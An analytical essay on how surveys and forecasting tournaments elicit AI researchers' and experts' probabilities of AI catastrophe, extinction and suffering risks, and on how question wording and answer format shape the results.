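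### Acquiescence and the case for agree-disagree items

Field's results also imply that at least 19% of respondents agreed both that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, a combination that is harder to explain. Some of them may fear catastrophes from less advanced AI. Others may have agreed with the statements regardless of their content.

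Researchers can detect acquiescence by giving people a statement and its opposite. The psychologist Jon Krosnick reviewed ten such studies and found that, on average, 52% of people agreed with a statement but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. The two numbers should match, so the form of the question alone accounted for about ten percentage points. Krosnick also co-authored the experiments by Saris and colleagues, in which item-specific questions scored higher on quality than agree-disagree items. They define quality as the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences of opinion rather than random error or the form of the question.

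Ten points would be a large part of Michael and colleagues' 36%. But most of this evidence comes from the general public, and acquiescence is weaker among people with more education, so the bias among researchers is probably smaller. Field's mix of statements for and against safety concerns also partly cancels out acquiescence in a total score, though not in the percentage for a single statement, which is what people quote.

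Agree-disagree items have other problems besides acquiescence. Respondents have to form a view on the quantity, judge how far it lies from the statement, and then convert that distance into a degree of agreement. The resulting answer can fail to show whether their view is above or below the stated value. Given the statement "There is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction", someone who thinks the chance is 1% and someone who thinks it is 50% should both disagree.

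The format still has advantages. It is fast. Michael and colleagues used one set of answer options for subjects from peer review to carbon emissions, whereas item-specific questions would have needed new options for almost every item. It is also familiar, so respondents need no instructions on how to state small probabilities. And it produces percentages that are easy to compare. Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how many of their peers would agree with each statement. For example, only 17% believed scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, while the average prediction was 47%. This comparison would be much harder with full probability distributions.

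Comparability is the strongest of these arguments, but it holds only for identical wording. If similar people rate the same statement every two years, a constant bias doesn't affect the trend. But 36% agreement about nuclear-scale catastrophe isn't comparable with 77% agreement about professional concern. The format also works better for subjects like whether governments should regulate NLP systems, a statement Michael and colleagues included, because agreement is much of what one wants to know there. It suits the chance of a catastrophe less well, because that is a quantity a survey can ask for directly.

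### Concern about the next thirty years

Besides asking for probabilities, the AI Impacts surveys ask researchers how much concern various scenarios warrant over the next thirty years. These questions are item-specific, so acquiescence is less of a problem. Portfolio reports the shares of researchers who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern in the December 2024 round.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
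|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| Manipulation of public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools such as engineered viruses; authoritarian regimes control their populations; inequality grows | 69–72% each |
| A very powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

The ratings do not show that researchers consider deepfakes worse than a catastrophe caused by AI, or a more important problem.

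Concern depends on probability as well as severity, so a higher concern rating doesn't show that a researcher thinks an outcome would be worse. For example, the probability of deepfakes is close to 100% because they already exist, and a researcher can be extremely concerned about them without thinking they are nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

The survey doesn't collect the numbers needed to tell whether deepfakes are the more important problem in terms of expected severity. Suppose a researcher thinks the spread of false information is 95% likely and a thousandth as bad as extinction. Its expected severity is then 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095. If she also gives a 5% probability to an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, the catastrophe's expected severity is 0.05, more than 50 times as high. She may still choose "extreme" for false information, because it is almost certain and already doing damage,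 and "a little" for the catastrophe, because it probably won't happen. For her, the catastrophe has the higher expected severity as long as its probability is above roughly 0.1%. Another researcher could give the same ratings and probabilities but think that false information could wreck democracy, and so consider it a tenth as bad as extinction. For him, its expected severity is 0.095, which is higher than the catastrophe's 0.05.

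The percentages also count only how many people chose one of the top two answers, so a scenario that substantially concerns 83% gets a higher figure than one that extremely concerns 43%. "Extreme" is the highest answer, so a researcher who chooses it for deepfakes cannot express greater concern about extinction or anything worse.

In the same survey, concern and probability seem only loosely connected. On the extinction questions, 51% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, but only 43% found an AI-caused catastrophe substantially or extremely concerning. If the two questions had similar respondents, at least 8% of them think something like extinction has a 10% or greater chance of happening, yet have little or no concern about such a catastrophe. Perhaps they expect it only after the thirty-year period, or expect people rather than AI systems to cause it.

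The last possibility is a reason not to treat the bottom rows as the only catastrophic ones. An engineered virus could kill billions of people, and around 70% of respondents found that scenario substantially or extremely concerning. None of the scenarios Portfolio reports deals with the suffering of animals or AI systems.

### What worries researchers most

In all the questions so far, the survey designers chose which dangers respondents would think about. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, instead asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire; the analyzed responses are about 4% of the number invited.

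Of these respondents, 3,718 wrote something in the box. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%.

The 3.4% depends partly on how the coders divided answers into categories. They had a separate category for worries about alignment and control, meaning whether AI follows human values and stays under human control (4.0%). They also counted disempowerment separately (1.0%), although AI Impacts includes it in the same question as extinction. Adding "advanced AI" (2.0%) and unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) brings the total to 12%. This is a generous upper limit, because many of these answers have nothing to do with extinction and some may appear in more than one category.

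Even 12% is far below the 43% and 46% in the AI Impacts ratings, but the questions differ. The AI Impacts respondents could express concern about every scenario on the list, whereas respondents to this survey had to name one. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still name misinformation, because she sees it every day. The 3.4% therefore doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, as Portfolio also points out. It also doesn't show that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence, although O'Donovan and colleagues suggest it does. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed.

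The question measures what comes to mind first when nobody has suggested an answer, so neither acquiescence nor a list of frightening scenarios can have inflated the figure. It is good evidence that existential risk isn't the main worry of most AI researchers, though someone who had read only the extinction percentages might easily assume it is.

An open-ended question also doesn't limit how severe an outcome respondents can describe. A respondent could have written that AI might create suffering on an astronomical scale, and the full answer would have been recorded. But the coders had no category for suffering, so they would probably have grouped the answer with human extinction under existential risk, which covers fears of "catastrophic or irreversible harm". Anyone with access to the original answers could still recode them to separate the two, which isn't possible with a rating scale.

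### The survey reported in November 2026

Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (7 November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is probably the survey that the news site Cybernews ran online from 1 to 9 October among 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the Cybernews survey, 39.2% wanted to slow development and 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily, a total of 54.9%.

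Cybernews addressed catastrophe in several ways. The table combines Playtech's figures with one from a French report, Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, so the English wording of the questions is approximate.

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How plausible is it that self-improving AI will be a major risk to humanity within five years? | very or somewhat plausible | 63.7% |
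| How probable is a catastrophe caused by AI this century? | at least 10% | over 40% |
| What is the biggest risk from AI in the next ten years? | AI that pursues goals its designers didn't intend | 20.4% |
| What long-term impact will AI have on humanity? | extremely negative | 9.7% |

Between a tenth and almost two thirds of the same 103 people seem alarmed, depending on the question. Chance can't explain a range that wide, even though the sample is small enough that the 63.7% could be off by nine points in either direction.

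The highest figure is for the weakest claim. A risk is only a possibility, so calling a major risk plausible means that disaster might be possible. The question also concerns systems that can improve themselves, which only 26.2% of respondents believe already exist. Alliancy omits this condition in its opening sentences, reporting that nearly two thirds of researchers consider it plausible that AI will become a major threat within five years.

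The lowest figure comes from a question that allows only one answer. A researcher who gives 30% to extinction and 70% to a wonderful future would probably choose a positive impact, and the survey would not record the 30%. The probability question is the most informative of the four, but "catastrophe" can mean anything from a collapsed power grid to the end of humanity, and respondents who gave 10% may have had very different events in mind.

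### Three questions in place of one statement

No survey in this section includes a statement specifically about suffering risks. An obvious one in the usual style would be "AI could plausibly cause so much suffering that human extinction would have been better." As with the similar statement discussed earlier, people could disagree because of how likely or how severe they think the outcome would be, or because they are unsure.

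Separate questions can distinguish these reasons. Respondents first need a definition, for example: "Imagine a future in which AI leads to at least 1,000 times as much suffering as there has been on Earth so far. Count all beings that can suffer, including animals and AI systems." The threshold of 1,000 is arbitrary, but it is the same for every respondent.

| What it measures | Question | Possible answers |
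|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely is it that such a future will come about? | a percentage, with decimals allowed |
| Severity | If it did, how bad would it be compared with human extinction that leaves nobody suffering? | less bad; equally bad; worse, by a factor of …; worse by more than any factor; can't compare them |
| Confidence | What are the lowest and highest probabilities you would consider reasonable? | two percentages |

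Suppose three researchers disagree with the original statement. The first thinks the probability is 0.01%, within a range of 0.001% to 0.1%, but considers the outcome 1,000 times as bad as extinction. The second thinks the probability is 5%, within a range of 2% to 10%, and considers the outcome as bad as extinction. The third thinks the probability is 1% but wouldn't rule out anything between 0 and 30%, and considers the outcome ten times as bad as extinction.

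If extinction has a badness of 1, the three researchers' expected severities are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1. The second researcher has the lowest expected severity, despite giving by far the highest probability. The first and third have the same expected severity but could want different things. Further research would be most useful to the third, because if it raised her probability to 30%, her expected severity would be 3, thirty times her current figure.

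Surveys should also ask the severity question of people who answer 0% to the first question. Otherwise researchers can't tell whether those people would care about such a future if they came to believe it could happen.

If Michael and colleagues had replaced each of their 32 statements with three questions, their survey would have had about a hundred questions, and few people would have finished it. The approach makes sense only for the few statements where the quantities matter. To keep its results comparable with older ones, a survey could give the original statement to a random half of the sample and the three questions to the other half.

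## Surveys that define catastrophe as lost future value

Researchers can ask survey respondents whether the future will turn out far worse than it could have been, instead of naming an event such as extinction or nuclear war. Two surveys of people who work on AI safety and governance took this approach in 2020 and 2021. The wording covers almost every way the future could go badly, including most suffering risks, but each respondent has to decide what makes a future good.

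### Bensinger's two questions

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, sent a short survey to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. According to AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), he reached them through MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and three other organizations, and wrote to people who had recently left OpenAI. He received 44 responses (about 38%).

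Both questions asked how likely it is that the future's overall value will be "drastically less than it could have been", but each named a different cause.

| Cause named in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" | 20% | about 30% |
| "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" | 30% | about 40% |

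The answers can differ because researchers might solve the technical problem but the companies building AI might ignore the solution. One respondent gave 20% and 90%, explaining that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Others gave similar answers to both questions, but their estimates varied widely. One gave about 2% for both, and another gave 98% and 96%.

"Less than it could have been" implies a comparison with some other future. For the first question, Bensinger described this alternative as a world otherwise like ours that puts a huge effort into AI safety, for instance by having ten thousand top researchers work on it for 200 years before anyone builds AGI. He told respondents not to compare our future with one in which God hands humanity a perfect program. The second question had no such note, and one respondent asked which worlds to compare.

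### An empty universe and a hellish one

Suppose a respondent gives the best achievable future a value of 100 and a lifeless universe a value of 0. The other values in this table are made up.

| Future | Value | Share of the best case lost | Drastically less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilization flourishes but loses a tenth of the galaxies it could have reached | 90 | 10% | depends on the threshold |
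| A world dictatorship lasts forever, and most lives are barely worth living | 5 | 95% | yes |
| AI kills everyone and leaves the universe lifeless | 0 | 100% | yes |
| AI fills the universe with minds that suffer | −100 | 200% | yes |

The main advantage of this definition is its breadth. It covers the dictatorship, an example of lock-in, in which a bad state of affairs becomes permanent, even if nobody dies. It also covers a future in which people flourish while vast numbers of artificial minds suffer, as long as the respondent cares about those minds. The same future would count as "extremely good" for humanity in the AI Impacts surveys. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, classifies suffering risks as existential risks on similar grounds, because they drastically curtail what life from Earth could achieve.

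The drawback is that the last two rows produce the same answer. For this respondent, the difference in value between a lifeless universe and a hellish one is as large as that between the best future and a lifeless one, but the survey records only that the lifeless and hellish futures both fall below the threshold.

Some suffering risks don't reach the threshold for people who weigh happiness and suffering equally. In Althaus and Gloor's example, an event adds unhappy beings to a far larger happy population. These people would say the future has lost about a ten-billionth of its value, which is hardly drastic, while someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture might say it has lost all its value.

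People also disagree about the best case. The essay *P(utopia) is more important than P(doom)* describes a future in which humans populate every reachable galaxy, with ten billion happy people around each star, and calls it "mediocre". One commenter wrote that an AI aligned with normal human values "seems like a big win". Two people with these views could make identical predictions about what AI will do and still give opposite answers to a question about lost value.

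### How much loss is drastic

Several respondents commented that their answers depended heavily on the wording. One was unsure whether to include a future that is great but could have been drastically better, or only destruction and futures of negative value, and gave 20% to both questions as a compromise. Another gave 50% to the second question but said that this included futures in which humanity never builds AI capable of bringing about a nearly ideal world. On a narrower reading, this respondent's answer was 15%.

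In the online discussion of the results, a reader asked whether "drastically" meant a relative or an absolute loss. If the future could be astronomically good, losing 0.1% of it would be an enormous absolute loss but would leave 99.9%. Bensinger replied that he meant a large relative loss, and that respondents could have inferred this from the survey's title, "Existential risk from AI". On the absolute reading, almost any delay would be a catastrophe, since, as he understood it, humanity loses hundreds of thousands of stars for each day it puts off settling space.

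That left open how large the relative loss has to be. Bensinger would count the loss of 10% of all reachable galaxies as an existential catastrophe. Other participants thought this threshold far too low and cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that an existential catastrophe leaves "very little" of humanity's potential. Bensinger answered that it was perhaps just as well he had not put his own threshold in the survey. After looking up Bostrom's definition, he concluded that Bostrom's view was similar to Ord's.

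He also argued that the threshold makes little difference in practice, because if AI goes wrong, humanity will almost always lose 98% or more of the future's value. This is a good defense for respondents who share that expectation, but not everybody does. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, William MacAskill describes a position close to his own, on which humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but the expected value of the future if it survives is less than 10% of that of the best feasible futures. Whether such a shortfall counts under Bensinger's questions depends on whether the respondent blames AI for it.

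Bensinger agreed that a number would have been better. Participants suggested asking about several thresholds, such as losses of 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%, or asking for the expected fraction of the future's value that will be lost.

The last suggestion is the most useful for suffering risks because the answer combines probability and severity. With the values in the table, a researcher who gives 90% to the best future and 10% to a lifeless universe expects to lose 10% of the value. If she gives the 10% to the hellish future instead, she expects to lose 20%. But the instructions would have to state that a loss can exceed 100%. Otherwise many people would treat a lifeless universe as the largest possible loss and would answer 10% in both cases.

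### Scenarios given a catastrophe

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed a similar group in August 2020. They invited 135 researchers, and 75 (56%) responded. They used Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe and attributed a catastrophe to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. They explicitly included cases in which humanity survives but falls permanently and drastically short of its potential because it used AI poorly.

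The survey was mainly about how such a catastrophe would come about. Respondents assumed that one had occurred and gave probabilities for five scenarios and an "other" category. The last column of this table adds a hypothetical way each scenario could lead to vast suffering.

| Scenario in the survey | How it could involve a suffering risk |
|---|---|
| One AI system with hostile goals quickly comes to dominate the world | It runs simulations of conscious minds and mistreats them |
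| Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, push humans out | They create sentient workers and control them through pain |
| AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about | They maximize output with sentient programs whose pain nobody measures |
| AI contributes to a war between humans | One side carries out a threat to create suffering minds |
| Someone deliberately misuses AI | A dictator keeps his enemies alive forever to torture them |

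The scenarios could therefore include suffering risks, but the results don't show how much of the probability belongs to them. The survey sorts catastrophes by cause, and almost any cause could lead to a lifeless universe or a hellish one. In the first scenario, the future will contain "very little of what we value", which is true of both.

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". Individual answers varied much more than the medians did. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. Respondents also had little confidence in their own figures, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds for a fair die).

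Asking respondents to assume that a catastrophe has happened keeps their estimates large enough to work with. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, and that 5% of such catastrophes would result from war. The probability of a catastrophe from an AI-related war is then 1% × 5% = 0.05%. She would have to enter this as 0 in a survey that accepts only whole percentages, but she can enter 5% if she is told to assume that a catastrophe has happened.

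She still needs the 1% to get back to the unconditional probability, and Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that respondents' estimates of that number ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Across that range, the same 5% for war becomes anything from 0.005% to 5%. Conditional questions are also difficult for people who think a catastrophe is almost impossible, because they have to imagine how they might be wrong. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett did try to limit their survey to people who had taken the time to form their own views, and they told respondents to skip any scenario they had considered for less than an hour.

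The same method would work for the outcome of a catastrophe. A survey could ask, "If AI causes an existential catastrophe, how likely is it that the resulting future contains more suffering than happiness?" A researcher who believes the overall chance of such an outcome is 0.2% might find it easier to answer 10% to a question about existential catastrophe and 2% to this one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which specializes in suffering risks, was among the organizations that Carlier, Clarke and Schuett contacted, so some of their respondents may have had a considered view. But the question would not cover suffering risks in futures that are good overall, because the condition excludes them.

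The survey found a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for the unconditional probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median for Bensinger's second question was 30%, which is odd because that question covers only AI systems that don't do what their users intend. This survey's definition also includes war and deliberate misuse, so its answers should have been higher.

Differences in who responded explain much of the gap between the two surveys' means but little of the gap between their medians. Of the people who named their employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier one. The MIRI respondents in his survey gave a mean of 80% on his second question. Without them and those who named no employer, the mean falls from 40% to 28%, fairly close to the earlier survey's 23%, but the median falls only from 30% to 26%.

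The answer format may account for some of the rest. Bensinger let people enter any probability, whereas Carlier, Clarke and Schuett offered a list that began at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. Bensinger suspected that such a list makes low answers seem normal, though it also lets someone who believes the chance is 0.01% say so. One of the people who ran the 2020 survey suggested that the wording also mattered, because "drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely than "existential catastrophe", which some respondents may have taken to mean extinction despite the definition.

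Readers make the same mistake. Astral Codex Ten, for example, summarizes the 10% as the probability that "unaligned AI will result in human extinction". This leaves out catastrophes that humanity survives and wrongly attributes those caused by war and misuse to unaligned AI.

### A return to extinction and disempowerment

A survey in February 2026 asked AI safety leaders, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The survey did not use the word "value". The respondents were attending the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism organizes, and 59 of them allowed the organizers to publish their answers. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

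| Survey | Outcome | Cause | Period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2020 | existential catastrophe | AI, including war and misuse | any time | 10% | 23% |
| The same survey | existential catastrophe | AI, including war and misuse | next 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | future drastically less valuable | AI not doing what its users intended | any time | 30% | 40% |
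| AI safety leaders, 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment | any | before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The figures don't form a trend, because the outcome, cause and period differ between surveys. The 2026 question doesn't mention AI, so a respondent could include an engineered plague or a nuclear war.

Naming the events makes the question easier to understand, but several respondents still brought up the value of the outcome. One would not count an outcome as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. Another excluded a future in which humanity deliberately hands power to successors that share many of its values. A third put extinction below 10% but disempowerment considerably higher, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. The third would apparently count a peaceful handover to benevolent AI systems as disempowerment,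 while the first two would not.

The question may also leave out the danger that these respondents most wanted to see addressed. When the organizers asked how the field should shift its resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more to go toward preventing a group of humans from using AI to seize power, for example to establish a permanent dictatorship. It's unclear whether "human disempowerment" covers this outcome, since some humans would remain firmly in control, but a question about lost value clearly would.

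A commenter objected that the organizers had selected people partly for their views, given them memos advocating certain priorities and then polled them. The organizers accepted that the guest list favored people concerned about existential risk, but thought that many had completed the survey before reading the memos. The memos matter more for the answers about resources than for the probabilities, but the selection affects both. The 25% therefore comes from a group who had mostly already decided that these risks were worth devoting their careers to.

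### Direct estimates of suffering risk

No large survey of AI experts appears to have asked for the probability of a suffering risk. *How likely are "s-risks" (large-scale suffering outcomes) from unaligned AI* asks whether most experts consider extinction far more likely than lasting suffering, and whether anyone has published even rough probabilities. Sotala said in a podcast interview that some of his colleagues thought extreme suffering might be more likely than extinction, though he added that this depends on many assumptions.

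Lukas Gloor said that he knew of no principled attempt to attach probabilities to his map of possible suffering risks. He also doubted that people usually disagreed about the probabilities. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering would act even if the probability were quite low, while someone who gives happiness equal weight would need a much higher one. He thought very good futures were much more likely than very bad ones, because a future civilization would try to bring about very good futures, while very bad ones require things to go wrong in very specific ways. He found it reasonable to treat moderately good and moderately bad futures as about equally likely.

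A few individuals have published probability estimates. In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, on his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik gives a 72% probability that human-inspired colonization of space, if it happens, will cause more suffering than it prevents. An earlier version of the claim said that colonization would cause "net suffering". Stafforini responded to that version in *My beliefs* and found that it could mean two different things.

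| What the claim means | Tomasik | Stafforini |
|---|---|---|
| Colonization increases suffering | 72% | 99% |
| Colonization leads to more suffering than happiness | slightly under 50% | 1% |

Stafforini's two answers, 1% and 99%, reflect the same expectations about the future. He thinks the future will contain far more happiness than suffering because the agents who shape it will strongly prefer happiness, but also that such a large civilization will almost certainly contain more suffering than there is today. He has since said that he puts very little weight on these answers and no longer endorses either number. The answers in the first row also use different baselines. Tomasik subtracts the suffering that colonization would prevent, which might include suffering on other planets, while Stafforini compares the future with the amount of suffering before colonization.

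None of these figures is strictly the probability of a suffering risk, because they are all conditional on colonization and none is tied to a minimum amount of suffering. If humanity spread to billions of planets, even a small amount of suffering on each could add up to vastly more than has occurred in Earth's whole history, which would meet Sotala and Gloor's definition. It might not meet the Center on Long-Term Risk's definition, which compares the suffering with the amount one should expect anyway.

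Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* quotes Tomasik's estimate of a 52% probability that AGI under human control would lead to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AGI. Stafforini, by contrast, thought that uncontrolled AGI would probably lead to no suffering. If Tomasik is right, a high probability of human disempowerment is almost no evidence about whether there will be more or less suffering, so the 2026 survey's 25% can't serve as an estimate of suffering risk.

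The most detailed scale comes from *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, an essay by Nate Soares of MIRI that Bensinger edited and expanded. It divides futures into seven categories. The best is "strong utopia", which realizes at least 95% of the future's potential value. The next two cover futures that are good but fall short of that. Another two cover futures that are no worse than an empty universe but not especially good, one with a lot of conscious experience and one with little or none. The last two are "weak dystopia", which is worse than an empty universe, and "strong dystopia", which is about as bad as physically possible.

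Soares distributed his probabilities over these categories for four situations, including one in which humans build a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals. He called the numbers rough and unstable. Unlike the survey questions, his scale separates an empty universe from a hellish one. But "weak dystopia" covers everything from slightly worse than nothing to almost the worst possible, and "~0" stands for any probability above zero but below 0.5%, where small differences could matter most for very severe outcomes.

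One reader started filling in the categories but gave up because the essay didn't define "value". The reader objected that if the answers depend on how it is defined, "we are stacking two questions on top of each other". Someone replied that readers should use their own idea of which outcomes are better or worse.

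## Eliciting very small probabilities in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most surveys are as imprecise about small probabilities as Soares's "~0". The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, ran into this problem in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Months of debate about human extinction hardly changed the participants' forecasts. But when the institute asked members of the public about extinction in a different format, their median estimate fell by a factor of 750,000.

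### Experts, superforecasters and a stalemate

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Superforecasters have an exceptional record of accuracy on questions about the next two years or less. The experts specialized in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general.

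Hadshar describes the tournament's four stages in a post written with the institute. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then worked in mixed teams, and finally saw another team's arguments. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive written arguments and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. A reader of Morris's post pointed out that the extinction threshold requires the death of 99.99994% of humanity, and guessed that many forecasters had in mind losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million survivors. Both definitions count only deaths, so neither covers torment that people survive.

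| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, at one point gives 6% and 1% as the figures for AI, but those are the totals for all causes. Estimates also varied enormously within each group, which the medians don't show. Excluding zeros, the highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about 100 billion times the lowest.

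The institute had expected debate to bring the groups together, but on the questions where they had differed most, such as extinction from AI, they differed nearly as much at the end. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that "neither side materially moved the other's views".

Some participants blamed the setting for the lack of convergence. They debated in comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But better conditions may not have helped much. In a later study by the institute, 22 people with opposing views on AI each spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject and still hardly converged.

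The experts who took part may also have been unusually worried. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which existential risk is a major concern.

### Accuracy on questions that have been settled

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were about equally accurate on these questions. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat a simple algorithm that assumed nothing would change.

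Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when they did so. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. This is some reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figure for extinction from AI, though someone who misjudges how fast AI improves can still be right about how dangerous it is. The institute found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their forecasts of long-run risks.

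A forecaster's record on ordinary questions would reveal little about whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the truth. Events with a probability of 0.38% happen about once in 263 tries, so it would take many hundreds of such forecasts to tell whether a forecaster gets them right. Common scoring rules also give forecasters little reason to distinguish between such small probabilities. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If humanity survives, a forecast of 3% gets a penalty of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% a penalty of about 0.00001, while a forecast of 50% gets 0.25.

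### Percentages and "1 in X"

In the institute's experiment on answer formats, which Grace and colleagues mention, 912 college graduates first estimated the chance of extinction as a percentage. Their answers fell between those of the two groups in the tournament. In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample saw ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then estimated the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "1 in X".

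| Median probability by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

For comparison, experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight on extinction from AI.

Besides changing the format, the second survey gave respondents examples of very rare events, and it took place later, when they had already met the subject once. The examples could explain much of the drop through anchoring, the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust too little. Both medians are slightly below the probability given for one of the examples, a newborn becoming president. But a percentage box also anchors answers, since it suggests a number between 1 and 99.

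A reader of the institute's announcement proposed an experiment to separate the effect of the examples from that of the answer format. One group would see the lightning and president examples as percentages and answer in percentages. Another would answer in the "1 in X" form after seeing more ordinary examples, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the first group's answers fell sharply, the examples would be responsible; if the second group's did, the format would be.

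The format itself probably affects the answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people generally find "5%" less risky than the equivalent "1 in 20". Someone who wants to express "possible but very unlikely" might therefore write 1% in one survey and one in a million in another. On this explanation, many respondents have a degree of worry in mind but no number, so they choose one that sounds right in the format they get.

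The lower answers are not necessarily more accurate. Estimates of the chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity this century are often around one in a million. An estimate of one in 15 million for all causes together, including nuclear war and engineered viruses, is hard to reconcile with that.

The experiment also doesn't show that experts would react the same way. Commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, an employee of the institute expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. This is plausible, but another commenter replied that an effect of six orders of magnitude could be much smaller among experts and still matter. If the format lowered the experts' 3% by a factor of only 600, a thousandth of the factor for the public, the result would be 1 in 20,000. Many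 people who would act on a 3% chance of extinction would feel differently about a chance that small.

For now, the size of any expert estimate is uncertain if it was obtained in only one format, though comparisons between years or groups that answered the same question are safer. A survey could settle this easily by giving each format to a random half of its sample. The format would probably affect some experts much more than others. An AI researcher who has argued for years that the risk is 30% is unlikely to write "1 in 10 million" because of an example about lightning, but one who typed 1% because it seemed the smallest number available might.

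### A belief of 1 in 5,000

Suppose an expert thinks AI has a 1 in 5,000 (0.02%) chance of wiping out humanity, and the survey asks for a whole percentage. The table shows what each possible answer implies for a population of eight billion. The last column applies the same answers to an outcome 100 times as bad as extinction, with extinction again scored at 1.

| Answer | Error | Expected deaths | Expected severity of the worse outcome |
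|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (not available) | none | 1.6 million | 0.02 |
| 0% | implies that it can't happen | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 50 times too high | 80 million | 1 |

A very small probability, rounded to the nearest whole percent, is 0%. But *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 0% means an event will certainly never occur. An expert who follows an instruction like this and thinks in whole numbers has to write 1%.

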